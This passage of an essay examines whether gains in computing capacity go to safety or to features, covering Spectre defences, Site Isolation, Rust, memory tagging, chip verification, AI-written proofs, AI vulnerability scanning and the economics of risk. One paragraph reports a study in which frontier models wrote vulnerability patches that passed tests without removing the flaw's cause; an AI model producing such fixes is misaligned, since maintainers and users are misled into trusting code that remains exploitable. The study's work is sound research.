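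Repairing the damage meant losing some of the speed. Operating systems began hiding their own memory from ordinary programs more thoroughly, which slowed every switch between a program and the operating system. The slowdown was very small for programs that rarely call on the operating system and much larger for those that do so constantly. Browser makers had a further problem, because a malicious page could carry out a Spectre attack using ordinary JavaScript. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how they tried to stop this. Most major browsers reduced the precision of their clocks to 20 microseconds or even a millisecond, and disabled a form of shared memory that web applications such as AutoCAD relied on. Changes to the way browsers compile JavaScript slowed some work by up to 15%. Chrome's JavaScript team concluded that the compiler changes were impractical, because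 they hurt performance and new variants of the attack kept getting around them.

Chrome's long-term defense against Spectre was Site Isolation. Chrome already split its work among several processes, programs that the operating system keeps apart, but pages from different websites could share one. A malicious page that could read all the memory of its process might therefore find data from the user's bank. Site Isolation limits each process that draws pages to a single site. The change took almost 450,000 lines of code. Google had started on it before anyone knew about Spectre, to reduce the harm from ordinary browser bugs. The new attacks made it urgent, and it launched on desktop computers in July 2018.

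Reis and colleagues measured Site Isolation's overhead by comparing equal groups of Windows users with and without it over two weeks in October 2018. The median user's number of page-drawing processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2. Each process was smaller, so the browser's total memory use rose by only 9–13%, from 610 to 685 megabytes for the median user. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to show any content. The delay in going back to a previous page rose more, from 177 to 227 milliseconds in the faster cases.

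The Chrome team accepted this because the attacks were so serious. Bug reports suggest that the protection worked. In the six months before launch, Chrome received nine reports of bugs that let one site bypass the barrier between it and another. It received only two between the launch and the 2019 paper, and Site Isolation limited the harm from both. Once Site Isolation was on, Chrome restored the precise clocks and the shared memory and dropped the compiler changes, using some of the protection gained from extra memory to recover speed and features.

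Phones had less memory to spare than desktops, and in October 2019 Chrome for Android was isolating only the sites where users enter passwords, according to Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019). Google made both versions of Chrome and both faced the same threat, so hardware probably limited the protection on phones.

### Memory safety on phones

Android's move to Rust depended little on spare hardware, because Rust does most of its checking when a programmer compiles the code. The finished program does little extra work, although bounds checks still happen while it runs. The move mainly required training programmers and fitting a new language into an old system. Google mostly left its existing C++ alone and wrote new components in Rust. In the first three quarters of 2025, its own Android code grew by slightly more lines of Rust than of C++.

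The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. In 2025, according to Vander Stoep, they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. The usual share across the industry is about 70%.

The number of memory-safety flaws fell from 223 to under 50, so their falling share can't be explained entirely by people finding more flaws of other kinds. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) gives a one-month total for flaws of every kind, which can't be compared directly with those figures. If a fifth of those flaws were memory-safety flaws, that month alone would have had about 40, close to the figure for the whole of 2024. Even a rise wouldn't prove that Android had become less safe, because the number of flaws found also depends on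 how hard people look.

The one memory-safety flaw that Google had found in Android's Rust code would only have caused a crash on many phones. Android's default memory allocator, the software that hands out memory to programs, surrounds large blocks with gaps that programs can't access, and the faulty code would have crashed when it reached one. Google's Pixel phones use this allocator, but in 2025 manufacturers could still leave it out, and Google was trying to make it mandatory.

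Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, which accompanied the iPhone 17 in September 2025, describes memory protection built into the chip. When a program receives a block of memory, the system gives the block and the program's reference to it the same secret tag. The hardware compares the two tags at each access and stops the program if they differ. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so the hardware stops a program that runs off the end of its block. When the system reuses a block, it changes the tag, so old references to that block stop working.

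Arm, which designs the processor architecture that most phones use, published memory tagging in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs. Apple found it too weak against attackers. In one mode, the hardware reports an error only after a delay, which gives an attacker time to act. The two companies worked on a stronger version, which Arm released in 2022, and Apple had its own staff try to break the system from 2020 to 2025. Google had already offered tagging on Android, but only to users who opted in. Apple turned tagging on by default for the core of the operating system and more than 70 other processes, and also builds it into its M5 processors.

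Apple says it devoted more of the chip to security than ever before, giving up processor area, speed and memory. It calls the effect on performance minimal but has not published a percentage. Arm's memory-tagging design stores a 4-bit tag for every 16 bytes, or about 3% of the tagged memory. Apple reduced the overhead by relying first on allocators that keep different types of data apart, and using tags only for the smaller blocks that this method can't protect.

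Of these cases, Apple's comes closest to a maker voluntarily spending scarce capacity on safety. The main threat was spyware that costs millions of dollars and targets very few people, so most iPhone owners will never face it or notice the defence. Apple does have a commercial reason, since it advertises its phones as secure. Its testers tried to rebuild known attacks against the new system, and none worked. But attackers' tools have since improved. The security firm Calif has reported that its experts, with help from AI models, took a week to build an attack on the core of macOS on a computer with this protection.

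### Does a low overhead explain adoption?

If overhead were the main obstacle, the cheapest protections should have spread first.

| Protection | Overhead | First available | Adoption | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds checks | 0.3% on average at Google | 1963, in Elliott's ALGOL | 2022 in Chrome, then Google's servers by 2024 | Google |
| Error-correcting memory | 12.5% more memory | 1950, as a published method | Standard in servers, uncommon in home computers | Server buyers, chip makers |
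| Web encryption | Under 1% of processor load at Gmail, far more on some sites | Mid-1990s | Gmail in 2010, most page loads by 2020 | Site owners, under pressure from browser makers |
| Site Isolation | 9–13% more browser memory | About 2009, in research browsers | 2018 on desktops | Google |
| Rust | Mostly training and new tools | 2015, first stable version | About half of Google's new low-level Android code by 2025 | Google |
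| Memory tagging | About 3% of tagged memory, plus an unpublished loss of speed | 2019, as Arm's design | 2025 in iPhones | Apple |

Among these six protections, those with higher overhead tended to have shorter delays. Bounds checks had the lowest measured overhead and the longest delay. Site Isolation had one of the highest overheads, and it reached desktop users about nine years after the first prototypes and six months after the public learned of Spectre. Six well-known successes are too few to establish a general rule, and they exclude protections that makers never adopted, but they show that low overhead doesn't guarantee adoption.

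The sixty-year delay for bounds checks overstates the neglect. Compilers in the 1970s were worse at removing unnecessary checks, so the overhead was higher. It would be fairer to start counting when the overhead became small. Larus had published the figure of about 4.5% for Singularity's checks by 2009, 13 years before Chrome turned on the hardened library. Singularity used a different language, so C++ programmers could reasonably have doubted that the result applied to them, but 13 years is a long time to go without measuring the overhead in C++.

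A high overhead can still rule a protection out. Chrome dropped compiler changes that slowed some work by 15%. Apple wrote in 2025 that no consumer operating system had solved one variant of Spectre, because the general defences took too much processor time. When the overhead was lower, the date of adoption seems to have depended more on who had to act. Google could turn on bounds checks across its own servers, accept the 0.3% overhead and benefit from fewer crashes. Encrypting the web required millions of site owners to act, and many waited until somebody else made it free and automatic.

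All these overheads are small compared with the growth in hardware. Growth at the pace of Moore's law offsets a 0.3% overhead in about three days and a 13% overhead in a little over four months. A computer whose entire memory carried the combined overheads of Site Isolation, error correction and tagging would need about 31% more memory, or roughly nine months of growth at that pace. The margin against some kinds of attack could therefore grow a great deal even if only a very small share of the gain from faster hardware went to safety.

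## Has verification kept pace with what gets built?

Memory tagging and site isolation limit the harm a flaw can do while a product is running. Engineers verify a product to find flaws before anyone uses it. Verification can take far more capacity than a 0.3% overhead, because the amount to check can grow much faster than the product.

### Why checking grows faster than building

Each on/off switch added to a device doubles the number of possible combinations, because every existing combination can occur with the new switch on or off. A device with *n* switches therefore has 2^*n* combinations. Ten switches have 1,024, twenty have about a million, and 64 have about 1.8 × 10^19. A machine that tried a billion combinations a second would need 585 years to try all those for 64 switches.

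Faster hardware helps surprisingly little with exhaustive testing. Each on/off switch added to a device doubles the number of combinations to check, a problem computer scientists call state explosion. A tester that doubles in speed can therefore cover only one more switch in the same time. If the same progress lets designers go from 1,000 switches to 2,000, the tester falls 999 switches further behind.

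Engineers limit the number of tests partly by keeping parts separate. Two blocks of ten switches that can't affect each other need 1,024 tests each, or 2,048 in all, instead of the about a million needed if all twenty switches could interact. Real chips fall somewhere in between. Semiconductor Engineering's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification* gives the rule of thumb that verification complexity grows roughly as the square of design complexity.

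Even if verification work grows with the square of a design's complexity, its share of a project's effort rises quickly. If a project splits its effort equally between design and verification, and the next product is twice as complex, the design work doubles and the verification work quadruples. Verification's share rises from 50% to 67%, and another doubling in complexity takes it to 80%. A company could therefore devote a larger share of its effort to verification with every product and only maintain its safety margin.

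Nobody can test every combination, so testing covers only a sample, but a proof can cover every case. For example, a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38, which is more than any computer could finish testing. The simplest design works the way children add on paper, column by column, with a carry. Each column receives two digits and a carry, all of them 0 or 1, so an engineer can check all eight possible cases. If every column is right and passes its carry to the next one, the sum is right for every pair of numbers.

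Formal verification uses proofs like this to show that a design meets a written specification, usually with a computer checking each step. The conclusion holds only if the proof's assumptions are true. One assumption here is that the factory wires the columns together as the drawing shows.

### The Pentium bug

Intel's Pentium processor (1993) divided numbers faster than its predecessor, the 486, by working out two binary digits of the answer at each step instead of one. It used a built-in table to choose the digits. A mistake in the script that loaded the table into the design left five of its 1,066 entries with a 0 instead of a 2. A flawed Pentium calculated 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

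Intel estimated that the Pentium's division error affected about one in nine billion random divisions. A billion random tests would have had only about a 10% chance of hitting it, but comparing the 1,066 entries in the chip's division lookup table with the formula behind them would have been quick.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, found the Pentium's division flaw in 1994 while adding up the reciprocals of certain prime numbers, when a Pentium gave him a different total from his other computers. Intel had already found the flaw and planned to correct it in later chips without an announcement. It said a typical spreadsheet user would meet an error once in 27,000 years, and at first it replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division. IBM disputed the estimate and stopped shipping computers with the chip. In December 1994 Intel agreed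 to replace any flawed Pentium on request, and it took a $475 million charge.

Intel then did much more formal verification. On the Pentium 4 (2000), its engineers found more than 100 bugs this way, and they thought that every other check before manufacture would have missed about 20 of them. For the Core i7 (2008), they relied mainly on proof to check the arithmetic units and dropped much of the usual testing there.

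### What chip makers spend on checking

Chip design is probably the best counterexample to the idea that makers neglect verification. The evidence comes from a long-running survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens, which sells verification tools and so has an interest in the subject. *Part 8* of the 2022 results reports that the number of design engineers on an average project grew by 2.7% a year between 2007 and 2022, while the number of verification engineers grew by 6.2%. By 2022 there was about one verification engineer for each designer, and processor projects sometimes had five.

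If there were equal numbers of design and verification engineers in 2022, the growth rates imply that nearly two thirds of the engineers added since 2007 went to verification. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for Moore's dividend. Designers also spent 49% of their time on verification, so with equal numbers of each, verification took about three quarters of all engineering time.

Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), which covers 604 participants, finds that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects are behind schedule. (Project time is a different measure from engineers' hours, so this doesn't show a fall from three quarters.)

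The survey also covers first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version of a chip can go into production without a redesign.

| Survey | First-silicon success | How the survey recruited people |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2020 | 30–33%, except 26% in 2018 | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | A sample provider, with screening |
| 2026 | 5% | A sample provider, with screening |

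The older figures come from Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* and Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, and the latest two from Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). In the 2010s, chip makers invested heavily in verification and their success rate stayed roughly level, as we would expect from the squared rule, but it fell after 2020.

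How much ground verification has lost is uncertain. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against treating figures from before and after the 2024 change in recruitment as equivalent. The fall from 14.4% to 5% isn't affected by that change, but 5% of the 320 people who worked on custom chips is only about 16 people. The 2026 survey also had an especially large number of participants from processor and AI-accelerator projects, which are among the hardest to verify. In *Verification Fails To Keep Up*, a panel discussion in Semiconductor Engineering, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, a competitor of Siemens, said his company's own survey was "not quite as bad" but showed the same trend. He added that standards had risen, so a chip that works but uses too much power now counts as a failure if its maker has to redesign it.

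A failed first version isn't a safety failure either, because the maker finds the fault and pays for another round of manufacture before selling the corrected chip. Dinesha Rao of Cadence, which also sells design tools, told the panel that the large AI workloads that reveal how a whole system behaves run fastest on finished silicon. Some companies may therefore be using the first version as a test.

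The survey's result for FPGAs, chips that buyers can rewire after manufacture, is more worrying because more bugs are getting past checks and into products in use.

Two explanations for the decline bear on how companies use added capacity. Mohan Dhene of Alphawave Semi, another panelist, said that companies now make two or three times as many chips in the same period without a matching increase in engineers. On that account, they used the gain to make more products. The other explanation concerns the separate blocks of switches. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products in which every block passes its checks but the whole still fails because of interactions between hardware, software and power. As designers connect more parts, testing each block alone covers less of what can go wrong. Siemens says its data can't establish these or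 any other causes.

AI hasn't closed the gap yet. In Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants report using AI in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated into the process.

### From one kernel to 123 libraries

Software makers have historically used formal verification much less than chip makers, mainly because it takes so much labour. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware). In 2009, researchers in Australia finished its main proof, which showed that the C code does what its specification requires, provided that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written machine code are correct. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for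 8,700 lines of C.

That works out to 435 lines of C per person-year. At the same rate, a million-line program would take 2,300 person-years. Faster computers would have helped little, because the shortage was of people who could write proofs.

AI models can now write formal proofs about software. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. In some cases it had to repair the code before it could prove anything. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The average per library is nearly 1.5 million lines,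 seven times the length of the whole seL4 proof.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source code by fuzzing, which feeds the code huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watches for crashes. Each library has one or more entry points, small test programs that pass the inputs in. Claude's proofs start from the same entry points but cover every input up to a size limit, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) puts at 64 megabytes. That allows more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs. The proofs show that for all of them the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

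They leave a good deal out:

- They don't show that a library gives the right answers. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square could pass.
- They cover the 239 entry points, so they don't apply to parts of a library that those test programs never reach.
- They assume a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a family of processors that few phones or PCs use.
- They cover programs that do one thing at a time, and many real programs use a library from several threads at once.

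The comparison with seL4 makes AI look somewhat better than it should, because the seL4 team proved that its code behaves correctly, while Claude proved only that the libraries' code doesn't fail in particular ways. But those are the failures attackers exploit most, and nobody was going to devote decades of expert labour to 123 free libraries.

Other teams have since proved more ambitious properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind verified key parts of the code behind the messaging app Signal. They showed, among other things, that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The proofs apply to unmodified machine code for Arm processors, the kind in most phones. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a small program checked automatically. The result also depends on about 26,000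 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust.

Human effort is still hard to replace for those 26,000 lines. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist, pointed out that an AI model can write nonsense in a proof without harm, because the checker rejects it and the model tries again. He also argued in *Prediction* (2025) that AI increases the need for proofs, since people can't carefully review all the code it writes. But a checker can't tell whether the specification describes the right behavior. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications.

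*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) describes an experiment that shows both the strength and the limits of a proof. Someone used Claude to attack a program that had a proof of correctness, running the program 105 million times. The attack found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including one in the runtime, the supporting code the program depends on.

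### Where AI's programming capacity is going

Proof projects use a small part of the programming capacity that AI now supplies, and most of it goes into writing and changing ordinary software. DORA, a research programme at Google, has surveyed software teams about this work for years. It measures throughput (roughly, how quickly and how often a team gets changes to its users) and instability (roughly, how often those changes fail or need urgent repair).

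DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals between 13 June and 21 July 2025 and drew on more than 100 hours of interviews and other qualitative data. Of the respondents, 90% used AI at work and more than 80% believed it had made them more productive. In *DORA 2025*, Harvey (2025) summarises the main result as better throughput, often with reduced stability.

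The year before, DORA's 2024 model had associated each 25% increase in AI adoption with 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% less stability, according to dxcoach's *AI Impact Brief*. So throughput recovered first as teams learned to use the tools. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told the technology news site TechTarget that this was no surprise, because there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

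This is close to what the claim about features predicts, but the evidence has limits. People reported on their own teams, and the survey predates the much more capable models of 2026. A correlation also can't show that AI caused the instability, since teams in a hurry may both adopt AI and break things. The *AI Impact Brief* quotes Laura Tacho, who suggests that the problem is the size of each change more than the quality of the code. AI makes it easy to produce a lot at once, and reviewers miss more in a large change than in a small one. If so, teams could recover some stability by giving up part of the speed.

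Work records show that some of the extra capacity reaches neither users nor safety. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* summarises an analysis by CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software companies. Across more than 28 million runs, average throughput rose by 59% in a year, but almost all the gain went to the top 5% of teams. Most of the others could write code faster without shipping it faster. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports a similar pattern in the company's own data, where developers with AI assistants merged 98% more code changes and completed 21% more tasks, but their organisations delivered at about the same pace as before. Both firms sell tools for managing this problem, but their figures come from records rather than people's impressions of their productivity. The figures suggest that checking and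 releasing code now limit many teams more than writing it does.

### More flaws found than fixed

AI has also greatly increased the number of known security flaws. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (CVEs) had gained more than 100,000 entries by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI.

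As with Android's flaws, the count has risen partly because the search is more thorough, and in that sense the surge is evidence that AI capacity does go into verification. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but the total has doubled, so attackers are exploiting about twice as many.

Finding a flaw widens the safety margin only after someone fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how far fixes can lag behind discovery. Anthropic launched the project on 7 April 2026 to give companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of what it reports.

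VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings as of 2 November, of which the ledger marked 217, or 0.6%, as fixed. These findings are candidates, which Anthropic's glossary to the ledger (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. Open-source maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about, so the number reported to them is a fairer denominator. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives 4,866 reports alongside the 217 fixes, a share of about 4%.

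Even 4% is low, and the backlog is growing. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes and 2,096 other reports in early September. Two months later, 2,770 more reports were waiting, with only 15 more fixes. Some of the reports were too recent for anyone to have acted on them. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, so the full project has probably done more good than these numbers show.

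People are the bottleneck at two points. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by October but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Then a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to understand each report and change the code. Reviewers working with Anthropic confirm 94.2% of the findings they examine as real, though that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service were not vulnerabilities.

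AI could also write the fixes, but it has been less reliable at this. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws under varied conditions, some with incomplete or wrong information. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and changed nothing else that mattered. Both models had a low success rate. They often blocked some routes and missed others, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and both companies have since released stronger models. But a maintainer who accepts a patch that leaves the flaw in place will probably close the report anyway.

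## Why does the surplus tend to go to features?

Thousands of companies build products on curl and other free libraries. They benefit immediately, but many of them pay nothing to the volunteers who have to read the reports of flaws. Checking can fall behind under this arrangement even if everyone is competent and well-meaning.

Economists and safety researchers have several explanations for why spare capacity so often goes to features. They could all be true at once, but each implies that safety will suffer most under particular conditions, so we can check each one against cases where those conditions were missing.

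### Buyers can see a feature but not a flaw

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. If half the used cars for sale are good and worth $3,000 each, and half are "lemons" worth $1,000, buyers who can't tell them apart will pay about $2,000, the average. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only lemons remain on the market. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) uses this idea to explain why bad security products drive out good ones.

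Taken literally, the example implies that even a few lemons would make the market collapse. With 190 good cars and ten lemons, the average is $2,900, which is too low for owners who insist on $3,000. Real owners often need the money and would accept a little less. If they would take $2,800, the market survives with ten lemons but still collapses with a hundred. The damage from hidden quality therefore depends on how common bad products are and how far good sellers will drop their price.

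Software buyers can try a feature in a few minutes. Judging security takes an expert much longer, and an expert who finds no flaws hasn't shown that there are none. A company that spends an extra year on security will therefore struggle to charge more for its product. In Akerlof's model, sellers know the quality of what they sell, but software makers often don't. Google didn't know about many of the bugs that bounds checks later exposed in its C++ code. But a company that can't measure its own security can't advertise it convincingly, so buyers still underpay for it.

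If buyers neglect protection because its quality is hidden, those who can see failures should choose it. Elliott's customers, who kept their array checks, and server owners, who buy error-correcting memory, fit this prediction. Apple's memory protection is harder to explain, since most buyers can't see it work. But outside researchers publish their successful attacks on Apple's products, so its reputation depends partly on security. A small, little-known company would find it harder to recover the same expense.

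Independent testing should help, but it matters who pays the tester. Under the Orange Book, an American security standard from the 1980s, the government evaluated products it intended to rely on. Under Europe's later scheme and the international Common Criteria that followed, the seller hired the evaluator, which gave sellers a reason to look for the most lenient one. Anderson was involved in about six disputed Common Criteria evaluations and found the approach unsatisfactory in all of them. Disputed cases are likely to be worse than average, but the incentive he describes applies to undisputed ones too.

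### Getting there first

Some products become more useful as more people use them. Developers wrote programs for the PC before the Mac because they expected more people to own PCs, and people then bought PCs because more programs ran on them. Switching later is expensive, so a small early lead can become a lasting monopoly. If a company delays its product for a year to make it more secure, its customers may already have committed to another product.

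Anderson thought this explained what people called the Microsoft philosophy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version ...". Critics blamed Bill Gates personally, but Anderson considered the approach perfectly rational in many such markets. A new platform also has to attract developers, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows 95 and 98 had very little security. Windows NT had proper access controls, but most applications ran with administrator rights, which made the controls largely irrelevant.

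This explains delay better than it explains permanent neglect. A company that has won its market has less reason to hurry, so we would expect it to improve security then. Google fits the pattern, since Chrome was already the most popular browser when it gained Site Isolation and hardened bounds checks. But a company also has less reason to please customers who can't easily leave. NASA doesn't fit, because it had no customers to win and its managers still cut other work before they cut programming.

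### Leaving the losses to someone else

A company may also neglect safety because the losses from its failures fall on other people, which economists call an externality. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but probably wouldn't spend even $1 to stop attackers from using those computers to flood Amazon with traffic.

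When an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

The American banks spent less in absolute terms and got a wider safety margin, apparently because they had a reason to find out what worked. Banking differed between these countries in other ways, so liability may not explain the whole gap. But hidden quality can't easily explain it, because every bank could examine its own systems.

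Some of the benefits of safety also go to other people. Matthes (2010) used German accident records and found that anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep a skidding car on course, reduced the damage in accidents that other drivers caused. A buyer pays the full price of such a system but receives only part of the benefit, so people will probably buy too few of these systems unless a rule requires them.

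### Drifting toward the edge

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered an explanation that covers organisations like NASA. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes people at work as free to move within a space with three edges. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first edge, its staff have too much work beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers push people away from bankruptcy and staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move them toward accidents.

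People notice costs and tiredness every day, but they often can't see how close they are to an accident. Backup protections can make this worse, because when someone bypasses one of a plant's independent safeguards, nothing visible happens. A shortcut that is safe while the other safeguards work may be fatal if a different department has bypassed those too.

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen connected the disaster to decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and docking, made at different times by people trying to keep costs down. Any one of them would have found it hard to see how the decisions fitted together.

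He doubted that widening the margin alone would solve the problem, because he expected people to adapt and move closer to the edge again. The change could make things worse if the new design also fails more suddenly, leaving less time to recover. He preferred to show people where the edge is and let them practise working near it. He thought a narrow margin that everyone knows about may be safer than a wide one that shrinks unnoticed.

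David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, calls a similar process the "law of stretched systems". In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (2002), he writes that people always stretch a system to its capacity and use any improvement to reach "a new intensity and tempo of activity". In his main example, from a history of the Gulf War, much of the equipment sent there was meant to ease its operators' work, but commanders used it to demand more of them.

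Capability gains don't go to features in every system. The software on Goddard's missions, for instance, didn't keep growing as computers improved. In a war, demanding more from soldiers with better equipment may also be the right decision.

A different weakness of Rasmussen's evidence is that it comes largely from accidents, so it mostly leaves out organisations that never drifted, or that drifted without having an accident. He does discuss one important exception, research by a Berkeley group on American aircraft carriers. The group found that crews could work very fast and very reliably, partly because several people were in a position to catch any mistake. Carriers avoid some of the drift by using a lot of labour for checking, which is the kind of spending a manager under pressure would like to cut.

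### A firm that uses up its own protection

A made-up example shows how better protection can lead to larger losses. Suppose a firm earns *x* from operating at intensity *x*, such as the speed of a production line or the number of tasks it gives to an AI system. It expects to lose *x*²/*m* from failures, where *m* is the strength of its protection. Doubling the intensity therefore quadruples the expected losses, and doubling the protection halves them if the intensity stays the same.

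The firm maximises *x* − *x*²/*m*. A small increase in *x* adds 2*x*/*m* to its losses for each unit it adds to its earnings, so the firm should expand until 2*x*/*m* = 1, or *x* = *m*/2. If it pays only half of the losses, it maximises *x* − *x*²/(2*m*) and chooses *x* = *m*.

| Protection (*m*) | Losses the firm pays for | Intensity it chooses (*x*) | Total losses | Losses to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
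| 1 | All | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | All | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | Half | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Half | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If the firm that pays for everything had kept its intensity at 0.5 when its protection doubled, its losses would have fallen from 0.25 to 0.125. Instead, it chooses to double its intensity, and its losses rise to 0.5. For the firm that pays half, the same doubling of protection raises the losses from 1 to 2.

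This result depends on the formula. If each doubling of intensity brought in the same extra income, instead of twice as much as the one before, total losses would stay the same when protection improved. If earnings levelled off faster than that, losses would fall. They would also fall if something kept the firm from expanding. With *m* = 2, a rule or a shortage of customers that held *x* at 0.7 or less would keep losses below the original 0.25. A reactor's licensed power is such a limit, although the American regulator raised it for plants with better instruments.

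Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains a model of competition between AI developers that Robert Trager and four co-authors developed in 2022. In the model, a company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system, provided that it avoids a disaster. Suppose researchers discover a cheap way to make AI safer, and every company learns about it. Each company could keep its system's performance the same and run less risk, or it could build a more capable system at the old level of risk. It has a strong reason to build the more capable system if its rivals might do so. This competition can cancel the entire safety benefit.

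The made-up firm is a more extreme case, because its losses rise even though it has no rivals. Modeling Cooperation says a safety discovery can increase total risk in Trager's model too, but only under assumptions that are "highly unlikely to apply in practice". One is that the discovery works at every level of performance. The made-up example depends on much the same assumption, since doubling *m* halves the firm's losses however hard it runs. Real safeguards may well work worse on systems more powerful than the ones they were built for, which would give a careful firm a reason to expand less.

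Trager's model also has something like the limit on *x*. Companies may already have pushed performance so far that going further would be prohibitively expensive. A safety discovery then always reduces risk, because they can't use it to go faster. A small discovery may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, since those companies are more likely to be at the limit already. Companies that have been holding back have room to speed up, so only a large discovery is sure to make them safer. In AI, however, better chips and methods keep raising the limit, so companies may not stay at it for long.

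Rivalry has different effects in different models. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states competing over a dangerous technology. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of another race model, advises against relying heavily on any single model, including the one it describes. We can't learn from these models how much protection people use up in practice.

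### What drivers do with safer cars

Most of the field evidence on that question comes from roads. Risk compensation occurs when people take more risks because they are better protected, which cancels some or all of the protection. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous after the United States began requiring seat belts and other safety equipment in new cars in the 1960s. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he concluded that drivers had begun taking more risks. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that his research assistant compared actual deaths with an estimate of deaths without the rules and found no benefit. Peltzman believed the rules had saved lives inside cars but caused more deaths outside them, which would make the extra risk partly an externality.

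Peltzman's conclusion depends heavily on his estimate of what would have happened without the rules. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) objected to his method. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) reran his basic model with richer data and found that the rules appeared to have saved many lives, with little or no sign of drivers compensating. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) did find some compensation, but the direct benefit of the equipment was much larger.

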